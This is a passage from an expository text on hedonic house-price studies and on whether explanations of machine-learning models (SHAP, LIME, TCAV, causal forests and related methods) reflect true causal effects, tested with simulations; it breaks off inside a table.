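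Economists would normally look for something that shifts supply without changing tastes. That is hard to find here because the market matches keen buyers with particular sellers, so sellers' traits are correlated with buyers' tastes. A bigger sample from the same year does not help. Banzhaf shows that observing the same households under two different price functions would. Without such data, an analyst can use repeated cross sections of sales by assuming that households always sort in the same order, with those who value greenery most on the leafiest streets. Other economists have assumed a particular statistical distribution for the unmeasured tastes. Analysts cannot test either assumption about people using prices alone.

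### Sorting, and who collects the gain

Buyers with similar bid curves buy similar houses. Rosen connects this to Charles Tiebout's 1956 argument that households choose neighbourhoods according to the public goods they offer, and that neighbourhoods therefore divide by income and taste. Rosen notes that richer households often buy more of every characteristic, but need not.

Sorting affects price comparisons in two ways. First, buyers may pay more for a leafy street partly because its residents are prosperous. A good natural experiment removes this confounding. Second, once trees improve a street, different people want to live there, and their arrival can raise prices further. A natural experiment does not remove this rise, because it is part of the trees' causal effect on prices. A treasurer forecasting property-tax revenue wants the whole effect, but it overstates what the trees were worth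 to the people who lived there before.

The price of a house depends on the marginal household, the one just willing to live there. If a policy changes which household that is, the prices before and after it reflect two different households' preferences. *Estimation of Welfare Effects in Hedonic Difference in Differences* (2024), a study of school redistricting, calls a version of this problem "Tiebout bias". It adds that the price effect can also differ from the welfare gain when the district that changes its policy holds a large share of the local housing market.

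Who gains also depends on who owns the house. Suppose a tenant values new trees at $400 a year and newcomers would pay $600, so the rent rises by $600. If the tenant stays, they are $200 worse off and the landlord is $600 better off, for a total gain of $400. If the tenant leaves and a newcomer moves in, the landlord gains $600 and the newcomer roughly breaks even, while the old tenant has to find another home and pay to move. A study of rents would find a $600 increase in both cases. Owner-occupiers enjoy the trees while they stay, without paying higher rent, but collect the price rise only if they sell.

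Moving costs aside, the price effect equals the total gain when an improvement reaches only a few houses in a large market. Raymond Palmquist showed in 1992 that the price function does not change in this case. Tenants who do not want to pay for the improvement can move to a house like their old one at the old rent, so they lose nothing, and the owners of the improved houses collect the entire gain as a higher price. A few replanted streets in a large city might come close to this, but a city-wide programme would not.

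### When the price function moves

Capitalization is the change in property prices that follows a change in an amenity. Let p₀ be the price function before a programme and p₁ the price function after it. For a house whose tree cover rises from g₀ to g₁,

p₁(g₁) − p₀(g₀) = [p₁(g₁) − p₁(g₀)] + [p₁(g₀) − p₀(g₀)].

The first bracket is a move along the new price function. The second is the shift of the function, which also changes house prices on streets where nobody planted anything. The shift may come from the programme, since buyers pay a smaller premium for leafy streets once they are common, or from unrelated changes such as a rise in incomes.

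Suppose that before the programme a unit of tree cover costs $5,000 on every street, and that afterwards it costs $3,000. Then

change in price = k − 2,000 × g₀ + 3,000 × (g₁ − g₀),

where k is a change common to all houses. The city adds one unit to streets that already have 3, and an analyst compares them with unplanted streets that have 1. Prices on the planted streets change by k − 3,000 and prices on the others by k − 2,000. The analyst concludes that planting a unit of trees lowers prices by $1,000, in a city where buyers pay thousands of dollars for it both before and after. Had the city planted the streets with 1 unit and the analyst used the streets with 3 as the comparison, the answer would have been a rise of $7,000. Both figures lie outside the range of $3,000 to $5,000 that buyers actually paid.

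These errors arose because the analyst compared streets that started with different amounts of tree cover and assumed that the price of tree cover had stayed the same, not because the streets differed in some hidden way. If the comparison streets also start with 3 units, their prices change by k − 6,000, and the difference between the two groups' price changes is $3,000, the new implicit price.

Kuminoff and Pope (2014) named this error conflation bias, because the estimate mixes willingness to pay with movements in the price function. They extended Rosen's model to show that trade among differing buyers and sellers makes capitalization differ from the welfare gain. They then measured this difference for school quality in five metropolitan areas, using boundary discontinuity designs. These designs compare houses on either side of a line between two school attendance zones, where the assigned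 school changes abruptly and most other things change gradually. Price changes understated parents' willingness to pay for better schools by as much as 75%.

In the worst case, then, an improvement worth $100 to parents would appear to be worth only $25 in a study of price changes. The 75% is the largest reported gap, so it shows how wrong capitalization can be in a real market more than how wrong it usually is. A city that weighed costs against such a price effect could easily reject a school programme that parents would gladly have paid for. The error can also go the other way, as the tree example shows, so an official cannot correct for it by scaling every price effect up.

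### A lower bound on the gain

Banzhaf (2019), in *Difference-in-Differences Hedonics*, accepts these criticisms but argues that analysts can still learn something useful from price changes. He compares three prices for the same house. Price A is what it would fetch if there were no programme. Price B is what it would fetch if the programme went ahead everywhere else but skipped this house. Price C is what it fetches with the improvement. The total effect, C − A, is the sum of an indirect effect, B − A, from the shift in the market, and a direct effect, C − B, from the improvement to the house itself.

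A difference-in-differences study compares the change in price at improved houses with the change at similar houses that the programme skipped. If both kinds of house would have followed the same trend, the improved house goes from A to C and its counterpart from A to B. Subtracting leaves

(C − A) − (B − A) = C − B.

The shift in the market cancels out only if the regression controls for each house's starting conditions, such as its original tree cover, and lets the price of every characteristic change between the two dates. In the tree example, this means comparing planted and unplanted streets that both began with 3 units of tree cover.

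Banzhaf then shows that the direct effect is a lower bound on the welfare gain from the improvement. After the programme, a household on an improved street could save C − B by moving to an otherwise identical house without the improvement. It stays, so the improvement must be worth at least C − B to it. Banzhaf measures welfare by equivalent surplus, the sum of money that would leave the household as well off without the improvement as it is with it.

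The proof extends this to a whole city in which people move, prices shift and landlords renovate. Banzhaf breaks the total gain to residents and landlords into

total gain = (extra cost to households of being held to their old choice of house at the new prices) + (landlords' profit on renovations) + (sum of direct price effects).

The first term cannot be negative, because a household that can choose any house never needs more money to reach a given level of utility than one limited to its old kind of house. The second is not negative as long as landlords do not lose money on their renovations overall. The shift in prices between A and B cancels out, because landlords receive whatever residents pay. So the sum of the direct effects is a lower bound on the gain.

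Banzhaf simulated 100 small economies, each with 1,000 households and 1,000 houses, to see how far the bound falls below the true gain. The bound was about 92% of the gain when the programme improved 10% of the houses, and 75% when it improved half of them. Kuminoff and Pope's 75% measures something different, the share of willingness to pay that price changes missed. Banzhaf's figures depend on the preferences and incomes assumed in the simulation, and a real city could have a wider gap. In *Recovering Direct Price Effects of Environmental Amenities in Housing Markets*, a simulation study of ways to estimate the direct effect, Chen, Mair and Moeltner (2026) note that the gap depends on factors such as how readily people move, and that better statistics cannot close it.

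The bound can fail. Banzhaf assumes that improving one house does not noticeably change the price of any other, which rules out neighbourhoods at a tipping point, where one renovation leads to many other changes. He also assumes that landlords' renovations pay for themselves in aggregate. A more common problem is that analysts leave out renovations altogether. If trees prompt owners to install new kitchens, the price increase includes the value of the kitchens, but the analysts don't subtract what the kitchens cost. When Banzhaf omitted changes to the houses from his regressions, the estimates exceeded the true gain. The trend assumption can also fail. If the city chose streets that were already improving, the estimate of the direct effect is biased even before it is used to measure welfare. For a change that makes a place worse, the estimate overstates the loss.

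Banzhaf applied the method to factories that emit toxic air pollution around Los Angeles, using nearly 140,000 house sales from 1995 and 2000. Between those years, the number of such plants within two miles of the average house fell by 8%. He estimates the decline was worth at least $6.2 billion to $8.6 billion in total, or $58 to $79 per household per year. The effect was slightly smaller when he held the price of exposure constant between the two years than when he let it change, so conflation bias was minor in this case.

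An official deciding whether to plant also cannot calculate the lower bound in advance, because it requires the price function that exists after the programme and the city has only the old one. Banzhaf (2015) cites Bartik's 1988 result that price changes predicted from the old function are an upper bound on the gain. In the tree example, a household on a street with 3 units could have bought a fourth for $5,000 and did not, so it values the fourth at no more than that. After the programme, it could save $3,000 by giving up the fourth, so if it keeps the unit, it values it at at least $3,000. Banzhaf suggests averaging the old and new implicit prices, which gives $4,000 here. A predictive model trained on past sales can at best reproduce the old function. Even if it satisfied every condition for a causal reading, multiplying its sensitivity by the planned amount of planting would tend to overstate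 the benefit of a large programme.

### Entry charges and the supply of housing

The usual hedonic regression uses the logarithm of price, which implies that an amenity raises every house's price by the same percentage. In the London model of Law and colleagues, a rise of 0.1 in the visual score goes with a 13% higher price, or £39,000 on a £300,000 flat and £195,000 on a £1.5 million house. An analyst who treats such figures as willingness to pay will conclude that people in large houses care far more about pleasant streets.

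Banzhaf and Mangum (2026), in *Capitalization as a Two-Part Tariff*, argue that this is partly an artefact of the formula. They propose that households pay for a neighbourhood in two parts:

price = entry charge + (price per unit of housing) × (amount of housing).

The entry charge, which they call a ticket, is the same for a cottage and a mansion. In their theory, it comes from limits on building. If developers can divide land freely and two small lots sell for more than one large lot of the same total area, they will keep dividing until the prices are equal. Price is then proportional to the amount of land, and there is no entry charge. If zoning caps the number of lots, the right to have any home in the area becomes scarce and has its own price. When the area improves, more households want one of a fixed number of homes, and the entry charge rises.

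Banzhaf and Mangum tested this on 17.3 million sales of single-family homes in 141 American housing markets between 2005 and 2012. They ranked neighbourhoods on an index of school test scores, distance to the centre, hazardous waste sites and air quality. Moving a median-sized house from a neighbourhood at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th adds $40,200 to its price, of which $31,100 is the entry charge. For a house at the 5th percentile of size, the premium is still $34,200. In markets where land-use rules are one standard deviation stricter, the entry charge rises to $42,200. Places with older housing, where past building has fixed the layout, show the same pattern.

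The size of the entry charge is less certain than its existence. Nobody sells a house with no land and no rooms, so Banzhaf and Mangum estimate the charge by extending a curve beyond the data. Its average share of house prices ranges from 28% to 80%, depending on how they measure the amount of housing. But the charge's link with zoning held up under all five of their measures, which would not be expected if the charge were only a quirk of the curve. The $40,200 comes from comparing neighbourhoods, so it is not an estimate of the effect of improving one.

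The choice of formula affects the estimate of who benefits. Banzhaf and Mangum calculated how home values would change if every neighbourhood with below-average schools got slightly better ones. In the median city, homes below the median size receive 51% of the rise in value under the usual percentage formula, and 58% or 63% under the two-part formulas.

Differences in housing supply also limit how well a price effect measured in one city applies to another. Where builders can add homes near new trees, prices rise less and more households enjoy the shade. If zoning prevents this, the same trees raise prices more and the number of residents stays fixed. The city with the larger price effect has not necessarily gained more. Its tenants may well have done worse, because the extra cost of living in the neighbourhood is the same for a small flat as for a large house, and poorer existing tenants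 may value the trees at less than the increase in their rent.

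## Simulations in which the true effect is known

A simulation provides information missing from sales records, such as what homes on a street would have sold for without its trees. The researcher generates thousands of cases from an invented rule and reveals only the columns a real analyst would have. To find a variable's true effect, the researcher sets it to a new value in every case, reruns the rule and compares the average outcomes. This simulates Pearl's do(T = t), and the researcher can use the result to check whether an explanation of a predictive model is right.

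### The subscription company

The company that Dillon and colleagues invented has 10,000 customers, and their program generates ten variables for each one before deciding who renews. The analyst gets eight of them. The other two, how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer encountered, stay hidden. The log-odds of renewal (the logarithm of the chance of renewing divided by the chance of leaving) are

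7 × (0.18 × need + 0.08 × usage + 0.10 × economy + 0.05 × discount − 0.0025 × bugs encountered + 0 × advertising + …),

where the dots stand for sales calls, other contacts with the customer, the time since the last upgrade, a constant and noise.

The formula omits bug reports because only the bugs themselves annoy people. Increasing the discount by ten percentage points adds 0.035 to the log-odds of renewal, which raises the chance of renewal by less than one percentage point. One more unit of need, roughly a standard deviation, adds 1.26 to the log-odds. The program also gives smaller discounts to customers with greater need, so the large difference in need between customers outweighs the small benefit of a discount.

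Dillon and colleagues trained XGBoost, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, on the eight visible columns. Discounts, advertising and bug reports were the three most important features in the SHAP chart. A manager who read that chart as showing causal effects would be wrong about all three.

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Why they differ |
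|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Larger discount, less renewal | Slightly positive | Need is hidden and affects both |
| Bug reports | More reports, more renewal | None | Need is hidden and affects both |
| Advertising | More spending, more renewal | None | Usage and recent upgrades affect both, and the analyst can see them |
| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | Other contacts, which follow from the calls, take part of the credit |
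| State of the economy | Positive | Positive | They agree |

The advertising row is the most instructive because every relevant variable is observed. The company spends more on advertising to heavy users and to customers with a recent upgrade, and both groups renew more often for reasons unrelated to advertising. XGBoost penalises complexity, so it favours one column that summarises several causes over the causes themselves. Including the confounders in the model was therefore not enough, since the algorithm could use advertising in their place. The mistake would also be hard to catch, because advertising more sounds sensible and the company would learn of its error only after spending the money.

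The economy row is correct because the program draws the state of the economy independently of everything else. Dillon and colleagues note that such independence is uncommon in real data without an experiment.

Most of the real effect of sales calls comes through other variables. A call adds 0.005 to the expression in brackets directly, 0.015 through the extra contact it creates, and 0.018 by raising the customer's sense of need. When Dillon and colleagues refitted the model with sales calls as the only input, the SHAP values came closer to the full effect. The full model had controlled for consequences of the calls, like the model that held street temperature fixed. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) proposes modelling each variable from its own causes and carrying a change in one variable through to those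 it affects, which requires a diagram of what causes what. He concedes that nobody can confirm such a diagram exactly in practice.

### Double machine learning

For advertising, Dillon and colleagues could repair the estimate with the same data. Double machine learning removes from both the feature and the outcome whatever the measured confounders predict, and then relates what remains. It has three steps:

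1. Train a model to predict advertising from the possible confounders, leaving out anything that advertising itself affects.
2. Train a second model to predict renewal from the same confounders.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and estimate how the leftover part of renewal varies with the leftover part of advertising.

In the example of trees and wealth, log price is 0.02 × tree cover + 0.10 × wealth plus noise, and tree cover and wealth have a correlation of 0.6. Predicting from wealth alone gives 0.6 × wealth for tree cover and 0.112 × wealth for log price. Subtracting these predictions leaves (tree cover − 0.6 × wealth) for tree cover and 0.02 × (tree cover − 0.6 × wealth) plus noise for log price. The slope between these two remainders is 0.02, the true effect.

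The first two steps are ordinary prediction and can use any accurate algorithm. The causal interpretation depends on the choice of confounders and on the assumption that some of the variation in advertising is accidental. If usage and upgrades determined the advertising budget exactly, no variation in advertising would be left for the third step.

For advertising, the method found no evidence of an effect, with a p-value of 0.85. If the true effect were zero, an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up 85% of the time. The method could have found a positive effect, as XGBoost did.

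The method failed for discounts. Dillon and colleagues controlled for every other visible column and still got a large negative effect, because the data had no column for need. The same thing happens in the tree example. If the analyst has only the noisy income survey in place of true wealth, double machine learning returns about 0.057, the same as the ordinary regression. Dillon and colleagues conclude that the only remedies are to measure the missing variable or find some source of randomness in who gets a discount.

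They also suggest that when analysts are unsure whether to control for a variable, controlling for it is generally safer. Unnecessary controls tend to hide or split a real effect, while missing ones tend to make nonexistent effects appear. This rule of thumb has exceptions.

### Failures with nothing hidden

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) found that many business studies treat explanations of models as facts about the world. To see how the resulting error varies with the data, they built 81 data sets of 5,000 cases each. The data sets have 10, 20 or 30 features, and the true rule includes up to ten squared terms and ten interactions. In each data set, one feature has a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 1 with another. The model has access to every feature that affects the outcome, so there is no hidden confounding.

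For each data set, Wang and colleagues searched several families of algorithms for the best predictor and explained it with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions around a single case. They then scored the explanations in two ways.

Direction alignment asks whether the explanation and the truth move the same way. Take one case x, raise or lower one feature by δ and leave the others alone. Let e be the SHAP value of that feature and G the true rule. The score is the share of cases and steps for which

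sign[ e(x + δ) − e(x) ] = sign[ G(x + δ) − G(x) ].

The steps are up to three standard deviations in either direction for SHAP, but only a tenth of a standard deviation for LIME, because LIME's coefficients describe only the neighbourhood of x. If the true change is negligible, the explanation passes only if it also barely changes. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

Strength alignment compares two rankings of the features by importance, one computed from the trained model and one from the true rule. It is their rank correlation,

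1 − 6 Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the gap between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. In a list of ten features, a score of 0.5 means that a typical feature sits about three places from where it belongs.

Both methods scored well on average. LIME's mean direction alignment was at least 0.9 for every step size but the largest, and SHAP did better. But in the worst data sets, LIME's direction alignment fell to about 0.5, and so did SHAP's strength alignment. Wang and colleagues report such failures in a "non-negligible fraction" of the data sets. An analyst with a single real data set does not know the true rule, and so cannot check directly whether the data set is one of the bad ones.

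Correlation between features did the most damage of the properties they varied. To see why, suppose two columns are identical, and the true rule gives one a coefficient of 0.8 and the other −0.3. The data determine only the sum, 0.5. One model may put all of it on the first column, another may split it evenly, and a third may put it all on the second. All three predict equally well, and none recovers the negative sign. A third of the 81 data sets contain such a pair, so some of the failures were unavoidable with any method. Partial correlation causes a milder version of the same problem and is normal in neighbourhood data.

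Wang and colleagues call predictive accuracy "necessary but insufficient". To test whether it is necessary, they trained models of varying quality on each data set. Between 70% and 90% accuracy, each additional five percentage points went with a gain of 0.104 in SHAP's direction alignment. One would expect this in data with very little noise, where an inaccurate model has not learned the rule. Where outcomes are noisy, low accuracy is weaker evidence that a model has the effect wrong. A randomized trial, for example, can measure a drug's effect correctly even if the drug explains 1% of the differences between patients.

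The second half of the claim rests on the Rashomon effect, in which models that predict about equally well give conflicting accounts of the same data. Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each data set, all within three percentage points in accuracy, and ranked the features by SHAP for each model. In one data set with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Across all the data sets, a feature's rank typically varied by about a tenth of the length of the list, and some features moved much further. Reporting one model and its SHAP chart in effect means choosing one of these rankings without checking the others.

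This suggests a check that doesn't require knowing the true effects. The analyst trains several equally accurate models and measures how far their rankings agree. Across the 81 data sets, that agreement had a correlation of 0.79 with SHAP's strength alignment and 0.70 with LIME's. Agreement between the models' predictions was nearly useless, with correlations of 0.09 and 0.02. The check works much less well for direction, which is what an official most needs to know before planting a tree or cutting one down. There the correlations were 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME. Averaging the ten explanations does not reliably improve alignment. Wang and colleagues report in their main text that averaging improved SHAP's direction alignment, but in their appendix that it lowered it, and in either case some data sets still had poor alignment.

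Agreement among models also cannot reveal a confounder that all of them lack. Any accurate model of the subscription company would probably show discounts lowering renewals, since that is the pattern in the visible columns. Ten such models would agree and all be wrong about the effect of discounts. Agreement is therefore only a weak reason to trust a ranking as a guide to action, though disagreement is a good reason to distrust it.

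### A known effect on a million real sales

It is unclear how much of this carries over to houses, because the customers and features were invented. Chen and colleagues added an invented effect to real data on 1.02 million sales of 594,802 single-family homes in 25 counties of upstate New York between 1990 and 2024. In each run, they placed 30 sites at random on the map and raised the price of every home sold after 2010 within 3 km of a site, by 5% on average. They changed nothing else in the data. Each estimator was then used to recover the 5% by comparing the affected homes with others up to 10 km from a site.

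Even with random siting, the effect is not easy to estimate, because neighbouring houses resemble one another. The homes around 30 random points therefore differ from the homes farther out, and the market price of those differences changed over the years. Chen and colleagues compared an ordinary difference-in-differences regression with the generalized version that Banzhaf's theory requires, in which the price of every characteristic may change between the two periods. They also tried the generalized regression using only repeat sales of the same house.

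Their machine learning candidate was a causal forest, which follows the logic of double machine learning. It calculates the change in log price between two sales of the same house, one before 2010 and one after. One random forest predicts that change from the characteristics of the house, and another predicts whether the house lies near a site. A third forest then groups similar houses and estimates, within each group, how the unpredicted part of the price change varies with the unpredicted part of nearness to a site.

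| Average error as a share of the true 5% effect | All runs | Runs with at least 3,000 treated sales | The same, with the best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary difference-in-differences | 62% | 52% | – |
| Generalized, repeat sales only | 67% | 54% | – |
| Generalized difference-in-differences | 53% | 45% | 39% |
| Causal forest | 54% | 43% | 37% |

The causal forest matched the generalized regression over all runs. It did slightly better in runs with at least 3,000 treated sales (sales near a site after 2010), but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference became significant after Chen and colleagues added distances to roads, railways, water and similar features, dropped sales from before 2000, and increased the number of runs from 500 to 2,000. They caution that the threshold of 3,000 may differ in other settings.

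The forest had a clearer advantage in its confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect in 95% of runs. In the large-sample runs, the forest's intervals contained it 90–91% of the time, while the regression's intervals, calculated in the usual way, contained it 82–87% of the time. A stricter calculation that treats each site as a single unit raised the regression's figure to 95%, but made its intervals nearly twice as wide as the forest's.

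Even the best-performing method is imprecise. Its average error of 37% is almost two percentage points when the true effect is 5%, and the forest's typical interval would run from about 1% to 9%. For a run with 4,189 treated homes at the region's average price of $134,207, the total effect is about $28 million and the average error about $10 million. A city deciding whether to spend $25 million on a programme could easily get the wrong answer from a single study of this quality.

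The two methods also fail in different circumstances. In another test, Chen and colleagues made the programme change the price function. When the change was linear in the characteristics of the houses, the regression accounted for it fully and the forest performed slightly worse. When the change involved interactions that the regression's formula could not express, the regression's typical error more than tripled, from 0.026 to 0.085 in log price, while the forest's rose from 0.024 to 0.033.

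The causal forest in this test uses the same components as the random forests in the Tianjin and Lucas County studies, or close relatives of them, so the difference between estimating an effect and making a prediction does not come from the algorithm. It uses prediction to remove what a house's characteristics would lead one to expect, then estimates the effect from the remainder with a before-and-after comparison that the researchers designed. Practices that are harmless in forecasting can ruin this estimate. Proximity variables such as the distance to a road help in the model of prices, but Chen and colleagues found that they must stay out of the final forest, where they make local price differences look like local differences in the effect. Giving the forest a separate indicator for every combination of postcode and year, a routine step in regression, raised its typical error from 0.024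 to 0.036 and cut the coverage of its intervals to 67%. An analyst working with real sales would not see these errors, because the true effect is known only in the simulation.

### Attribution methods designed for causes

Causal forests and double machine learning estimate the effect of one treatment that the analyst chooses. Many SHAP users instead want all the features ranked by how much changing each would matter. Two methods from 2026 try to produce such a ranking, or at least to correct the one SHAP gives.

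Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, trained a neural network on a very large number of simulated tables. The true effect of every column was available for each table, so the network could learn to estimate effects from the table alone. Its target for each feature is

E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)],

the change in the average outcome if someone moved the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. The network reports this in standard deviations of the outcome. They then tested it on new simulated worlds, 500 of each kind, and calculated the correlation between estimated and true effects:

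| Method | Linear, bell-shaped noise | Linear, other noise | Curved relationships | Hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Double machine learning | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Causal forest | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| LiNGAM | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| FADO | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

LiNGAM, an older algorithm that infers the direction of causation from the shape of the noise, is nearly perfect where its assumptions hold. Double machine learning and causal forests did no better here than SHAP. This doesn't contradict the previous tests, because Flaxman and colleagues ran both methods on every column in turn and didn't use knowledge of the subject to pick the treatment and its confounders. Without that knowledge, the two methods are about as informative about causes as an ordinary explanation of a predictive model.

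Instead of such knowledge, FADO relies on the worlds it was trained on. If the data could have come from only one set of effects, its estimate should approach those effects as the table grows. When several causal structures fit the same table, the estimate becomes an average over them, weighted by how common each was in training. If half of the weight lies on worlds where trees have an effect of 0.4 and half on worlds where they have none, the best estimate by FADO's criterion is 0.2, which is wrong in both. Linear relationships with bell-shaped noise are the standard example of such ambiguity, and hidden confounders are another.

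FADO's results are weaker on less artificial data. Flaxman and colleagues took real background variables, simulated an outcome, and added decoy columns with no effect. FADO estimated an effect below 0.01 for columns of pure noise, but 0.18 to 0.53 for columns that were only correlated with a true cause. An ordinary regression estimated less than 0.02 for those correlated columns. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that FADO reliably zeroes such proxies. In a real marketing experiment, they added a column that was the outcome plus noise. SHAP ranked it first, and FADO also gave it a large effect, 1.03, while estimating −0.01 for the email that the experiment tested. On 124 real randomized trials, FADO's estimates for the treatment had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' own results. That is encouraging for its use on real tables but gives little evidence about how it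 handles confounding, since in a randomized trial the plain difference between the groups is already the causal effect. Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking features, not for estimating effect sizes.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, address the bias that comes from controlling for a consequence. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

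85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 or 0, 15% of patients have it, and breakfast has no influence on who does. Take two patients with the same reading of 135. One ate 100 grams of carbohydrates, so a healthy person's reading would be about 125, and the chance of diabetes is 0.3%. The other ate 20 grams, a healthy reading would be 93, and the chance is 99.9%. A good predictive model must use this, and the Shapley values for carbohydrates are accordingly negative. Read as a causal claim, they would mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

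In a second simulated example, controlling for blood sugar reversed the apparent effect of body mass index, so that a high index seemed to reduce the risk of diabetes. As with the conservation status of streets, the extra control created a false pattern, contrary to the rule of thumb that controlling is the safer choice.

Standard Shapley values measure what a feature adds once the analyst has observed the other features. Martin and Haufe's revised values measure what it adds when someone has set the others by intervention. If someone has set a reading to 135, the reading carries no information about the patient, so breakfast adds nothing and its Shapley value is zero. Martin and Haufe tested the revision on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems with eight features. When the second feature was mainly a consequence of the first feature and the outcome, observing it pushed the first feature's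 coefficient far from its original value, while setting it by intervention left the coefficient unchanged.

The method requires a correct causal diagram and no hidden confounders, and the number of models to fit grows so fast with the number of features that Martin and Haufe do not propose it for large problems. It also does not identify which features someone could change to affect the outcome. In the breakfast example, glucose rightly keeps its high value because it indicates diabetes, but lowering the glucose reading in that example would not cure the disease. Similarly, if rising house prices lead owners to improve their front gardens, the revised values would still give weight to gardens. The quantity FADO aims to estimate is zero for both glucose and gardens.

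### Invented worlds and real ones

All of these results depend on the values chosen for the simulations. In the tree example, a wealth effect of 0.10 makes the naive coefficient four times the true effect. With a wealth effect of 0.01, the coefficient would have been 0.026 against a true 0.02, a difference few officials would mind. The simulation can't show which value is closer to the truth in London or Tianjin. Similarly, the proportion of bad data sets among Wang and colleagues' 81 depends on their grid of settings, so it is not an estimate of how many published SHAP charts mislead. The real proportion could well be higher, because their simulations exclude hidden confounders.

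FADO scores best on simulated worlds generated by the same eleven families of rules as its training data. This is a fair test of whether the network learned its task, but a real housing market doesn't belong to any of these families, and the marketing experiment gives some idea of how much worse FADO can perform outside them.

Chen and colleagues avoid much of this by using real sales, but they had to add the effect by arithmetic, so no household moved and no owner renovated in response to the invented sites. The computer also chose the locations at random, whereas a real city chooses sites for parks and factories based on land, politics or need. They expect that such targeting would harm regression more than the causal forest, but they did not simulate it. They also gave every estimator the correct 3 km radius, which no analyst of a real park would know.

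None of these simulations used photographs. Every feature was a column in a table with a fixed meaning, such as a discount or the age of a house. Martin and Haufe point out that causal diagrams need variables with fixed meanings, which the pixels of an image don't have.

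## Experiments that change a concept in the model's input

A researcher can experiment on a model that takes photographs by painting a tree onto a picture of a bare pavement, leaving the houses, cars and light unchanged, and running the model on both versions. The two pictures differ only in the tree, so the tree must have caused any difference between the predictions. The researcher doesn't have to list confounders such as the street's wealth, because they are the same in both pictures.

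The result is a causal effect on the model, not on the world. For the earlier model with tree cover as its only input, an edit would correctly give an effect of 0.08 on the prediction, although planting adds only 0.02. Editing can therefore show that an explanation misdescribes a model, but it cannot reveal confounding that the model learned from its training data.

### The causal concept effect

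Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the quantity that such an edit measures. For a concept C that an image either has or lacks, and a classifier f, the causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[ f(image) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(image) | do(C = 0) ].

This definition has the same form as the average causal effect of trees on prices, with the model's output in place of the price. The value of the effect depends on how the images are made. Pasting a fixed picture of a car onto a street can give a different effect from the more complicated process that puts cars on real streets. Similarly, "adding trees" could mean adding a row of saplings or a mature avenue. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which fails if two concepts exclude each other.

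Goyal and colleagues suspected that TCAV does not separate concepts that occur together. If cars and bicycles tend to appear in the same photographs, cars may be listed as a reason for the label "bicycle", even though erasing the cars would not change the label. To test this, they built data sets in which they controlled how often concepts occurred together and could compute the true effect. In the simplest one, each picture shows a single red or green bar, and a network learns to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The researchers varied how often each colour went with each orientation, then recoloured every test bar and averaged the changes in the network's output. In another data set, they pasted an object cut from one photograph into scenes of bathrooms and showers.

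| Data set, with the share of each class that has the concept | True effect | Difference between images with and without the concept | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red in 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, red in 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars, red in 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, object in 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, object in 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

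TCAV scores reflect the direction of an influence, not its size, so a score of 1.00 beside a true effect of 0.58 may be correct. The clear failure is in the top row, where the network ignored colour and the score should have been about 0.5 but was 0.76. When 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, the network still ignored colour, but the score was 1.0. Goyal and colleagues think the likely reason is the correlation between colour and orientation. That would be the fault described earlier for trees and wealth, where the concept vector picks up whatever accompanies the concept.

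Comparing unedited images with and without the concept also overstated the effect in every row. In a third data set, of handwritten digits that each had a typical colour, this comparison overstated the true effect by 64% to 111%.

These data sets show that the error can be large, but not how often it occurs. Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because networks easily confuse them. When the two kinds of room were easier to tell apart, the network learned to ignore the pasted object, so the object's true effect was zero.

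Real photographs can rarely be edited as cleanly as recolouring a bar. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and regenerates them, to make pairs of images that differ in one concept. When it generated both images of a pair from scratch, the estimated effect for the most skewed set of bars was 0.59, against a true effect of 0.58. When it made an altered copy of an existing image, the estimate was only 0.30, and in the row with red in 99% and 50% it was 0.04 against a true 0.39. An imperfect editor can thus hide most of an effect. It can also add a false one, because a generator trained on correlated images may draw cars when asked for bicycles.

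They suggest two checks for any such generator. Changing the feature that the classifier is trained to detect should change its output a lot, and changing a label that the researchers assigned at random should barely change it. In their coloured digits, the measured effect of the random label was 0.003. Failing either check suggests that an estimate is badly wrong, though passing both doesn't prove it right.

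### Restaurant reviews that people rewrote

Human editors can do well what a generator does poorly, at least with short texts. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each rewrite changed one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) and kept the rest. For example, a rewrite might make a rude waiter friendly but keep the praise for the lobster. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Five other people judged each text on every aspect, and in 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

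The effect of one edit on a model is the model's prediction for the rewritten review minus its prediction for the original. Crowdworkers also rated every text from one to five stars, so the data contain the effect of the same edit on human readers. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the rating.

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Rise in readers' rating (stars) | Rise in the model's prediction (stars) |
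|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
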